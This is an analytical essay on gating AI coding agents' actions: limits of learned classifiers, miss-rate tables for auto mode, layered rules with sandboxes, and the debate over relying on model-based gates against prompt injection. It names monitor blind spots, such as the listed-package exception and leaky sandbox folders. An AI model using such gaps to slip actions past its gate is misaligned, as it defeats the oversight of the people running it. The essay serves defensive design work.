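A low miss rate can still produce many misses if a gate makes enough decisions. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that a classifier cannot keep the total risk finite forever while continuing to be useful. The paper is about AI systems that repeatedly change their own parameters, with a gate that accepts or rejects each change. Let $\delta_n$ be the gate's miss rate at decision $n$, and $u_n$ the share of safe proposals it accepts. The argument has five steps:

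1. Safe and unsafe proposals overlap, so the classifier can't accept any group of safe ones without some chance of accepting an unsafe one.
2. Reducing the miss rate therefore reduces the share of safe proposals accepted. More exactly, $u_n \le C\delta_n^{\beta}$, where $C$ and $\beta$ depend on the overlap and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1.
3. For the miss rates to have a finite sum, they have to fall over time. Suppose they fall at least as fast as $c/n^p$, with $p > 1$.
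4. Then $\sum u_n \le C c^{\beta} \sum n^{-p\beta}$. This sum is finite if $p\beta > 1$, which a condition on the overlap ensures.
5. So even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept only a finite number of them on average, however long it ran.

The mathematics is standard, and the conclusion follows for miss rates that fall this fast. Scrivens acknowledges that it can fail for slower schedules that also have a finite sum, such as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$. To cover those, the paper calculates a limit for a fixed number of decisions. If the miss rates over a million decisions add up to 1, a classifier in the paper's main example can accept at most 87 safe proposals, whereas a sound verifier that recognised half of the safe proposals would accept 500,000.

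The figure of 87 depends heavily on two assumptions. The example assumes that the scores of safe and unsafe proposals follow bell curves only one standard deviation apart, which makes the classifier weak. It also adds up the miss rates as though every proposal were unsafe. If only 2,000 of a million actions (0.2%) are risky, an average of one miss requires a miss rate of 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in a million.

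The same formula gives very different results for other classifiers. The distances below for auto mode come from its published error rates.

| Classifier | Distance between the curves | Safe proposals accepted, if the miss rates add up to 1 | Safe actions allowed, with 0.2% risky and one miss on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that can't distinguish safe from unsafe | 0 | 1 | about 500 |
| Scrivens's main example | 1 | 87 | about 11,000 |
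| First stage of auto mode | 2.9 | about 30,000 | about 340,000 |
| Both stages of auto mode | 3.6 | about 126,000 | about 620,000 |

The last two rows are rough, because they extrapolate from 52 risky actions to miss rates far too low for that sample to measure. They also depend on the workload. On AmPermBench's commands, auto mode blocked safe and unsafe actions about equally often, which is close to the first row. Still, the table shows that learned gates can be useful over a million actions despite the argument. How much they can safely allow depends on how well they separate safe actions from unsafe ones.

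The overlap assumption holds for some agent actions but not others. Reading a public file may never be risky, so a gate can always allow it without adding to the total. Scrivens says the result may not apply to discrete sets, and tool calls are discrete. But for an action like cancelling a job on a shared cluster, safe and risky cases overlap completely unless the system looks up who owns the job.

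Whether total risk has to be finite is also debatable. Even a careful human reviewer who misses one risky action in a million would fail that requirement, given unlimited time. A company might reasonably accept such a rate forever if the work is valuable and each mistake does limited harm, but accepting it would be much less reasonable if one mistake could destroy the company.

Sound verification avoids the problem because its miss rate is zero at every step. Scrivens's verifier accepts a change only if the new parameters are close enough to ones known to be safe. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, all 50 sampled changes within the permitted distance were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 sampled outside it. The verifier therefore had no misses but many false alarms, as is usual for sound classifiers. In this test, "safe" meant only that the model still predicted text well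 enough, and the permitted distance relied on an estimated constant.

### Combining rules, learned models and sandboxes

A system can use sound labels where they are tight enough and a learned model elsewhere. For example, it could process each action in this order:

1. Written rules assign the lowest label they can justify for every possible situation.
2. The system looks up missing facts, such as who owns a job, and the rules use them to lower the label where possible.
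3. A learned model reads the user's request and may raise the label.
4. Anything still above the threshold goes to a person.

If the rules and facts are right, this system stays sound even on actions unlike anything in the model's training data, because the model can only raise labels.

Many companies would find that too many actions reach the fourth step. They could let a learned model lower some labels. This gives up soundness, but restricting which labels the model may lower can limit where misses occur. Suppose the model may lower labels only for job cancellations, risky cancellations make up 30% of risky actions, and the model misses 17% of those cancellations. The system's miss rate is 0.30 × 17% = 5.1%. If a shift made the model miss every risky cancellation, the system's miss rate would rise to 30%, but the system would still stop all other risky actions. Companies could set the model's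 threshold with conformal risk control, using risky cancellations as the calibration set.

#### How a sandbox lowers a sound label

How far a sandbox can lower the label of an unread script depends on what the script can still reach. On Younesi's scale, the labels might be:

| What the script can reach | Worst result | Lowest sound label |
|---|---|---|
| Production servers and the network | It permanently deletes customer data | R3 |
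| The user's real files, but no network | It deletes work that has no backup | R3 |
| The user's real files with a complete backup, but no network | The user has to restore the files | R1 |
| A disposable copy of the files, with no network | It ruins the copy | R0 |

The second and third rows differ only in a backup, which is separate from the script and the classifier. The last label applies only to running the script. Copying the results back into the real project is a separate action with its own risk, but by then the system can compare the files and give the classifier a list of changes. Akewar and Ranjan similarly suggest using a sandboxed run as one of the checks that rule out dangerous worlds.

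These labels depend on the sandbox working as described. A folder shared with the real machine or a forgotten network permission could make R0 unsound for every script.

Sandboxes also restrict useful work. Anthropic describes them as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. For example, an agent can't deploy a website from a sandbox with no network access. A gate must then allow or block the deployment, and that decision usually depends on what the user wanted.

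### Should anyone rely on a learned gate?

When Anthropic released auto mode in March, Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, objected to relying on a language model for protection against prompt injection. He called such protections "non-deterministic by nature" and said he would rather run coding agents in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections deterministically. He also noted that auto mode's default exceptions allow an agent to install the packages a project lists. If the list doesn't fix exact versions, the agent could install a compromised update. An attack of this kind had hit LiteLLM, a widely used package, that morning.

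AgentTrust's written rules always give the same answer, but they still missed 6.4% of dangerous actions in its larger test, so determinism alone would not solve the problem. A perfectly consistent classifier would also allow the compromised update if it followed the written exception for listed packages. A sandbox is better because it limits what an action can do even when nobody has recognised it as dangerous. That seems to be the best reason for Willison's preference, and it is strongest for new workloads, where a classifier's error rate is least certain.

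Anthropic defends auto mode by comparing it with what users would otherwise do. Users accepted 93% of approval requests, and some turned the requests off with a setting called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for the users who turned requests off, even with a 17% miss rate. The later study, in which professional testers approved 86% of planted dangerous commands, supports the view that ordinary approval offers little protection. But Anthropic also says auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to.

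The remaining disagreement is partly about which users would switch to auto mode. Suppose some of them had no protection before, and the rest had a sandbox or careful review that missed a hypothetical 5% of risky actions. If auto mode misses 17%, the miss rate falls from 100% to 17% for the unprotected users and rises from 5% to 17% for the others. Assuming everyone's agents propose equally many risky actions, auto mode then reduces total misses unless more than about 87% of the people who switch were well protected before.

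With AmPermBench's miss rate of 81%, the gain is 19 points and the loss is 76. Auto mode would then increase the total if more than 20% of the people who switch had been well protected. Anthropic's argument is therefore strong for work like the sessions in its own tests and much weaker for ambiguous operations tasks. Users who keep their sandbox and add a learned gate for actions that must leave it avoid most of this loss, because the sandbox still limits the actions that stay inside it.
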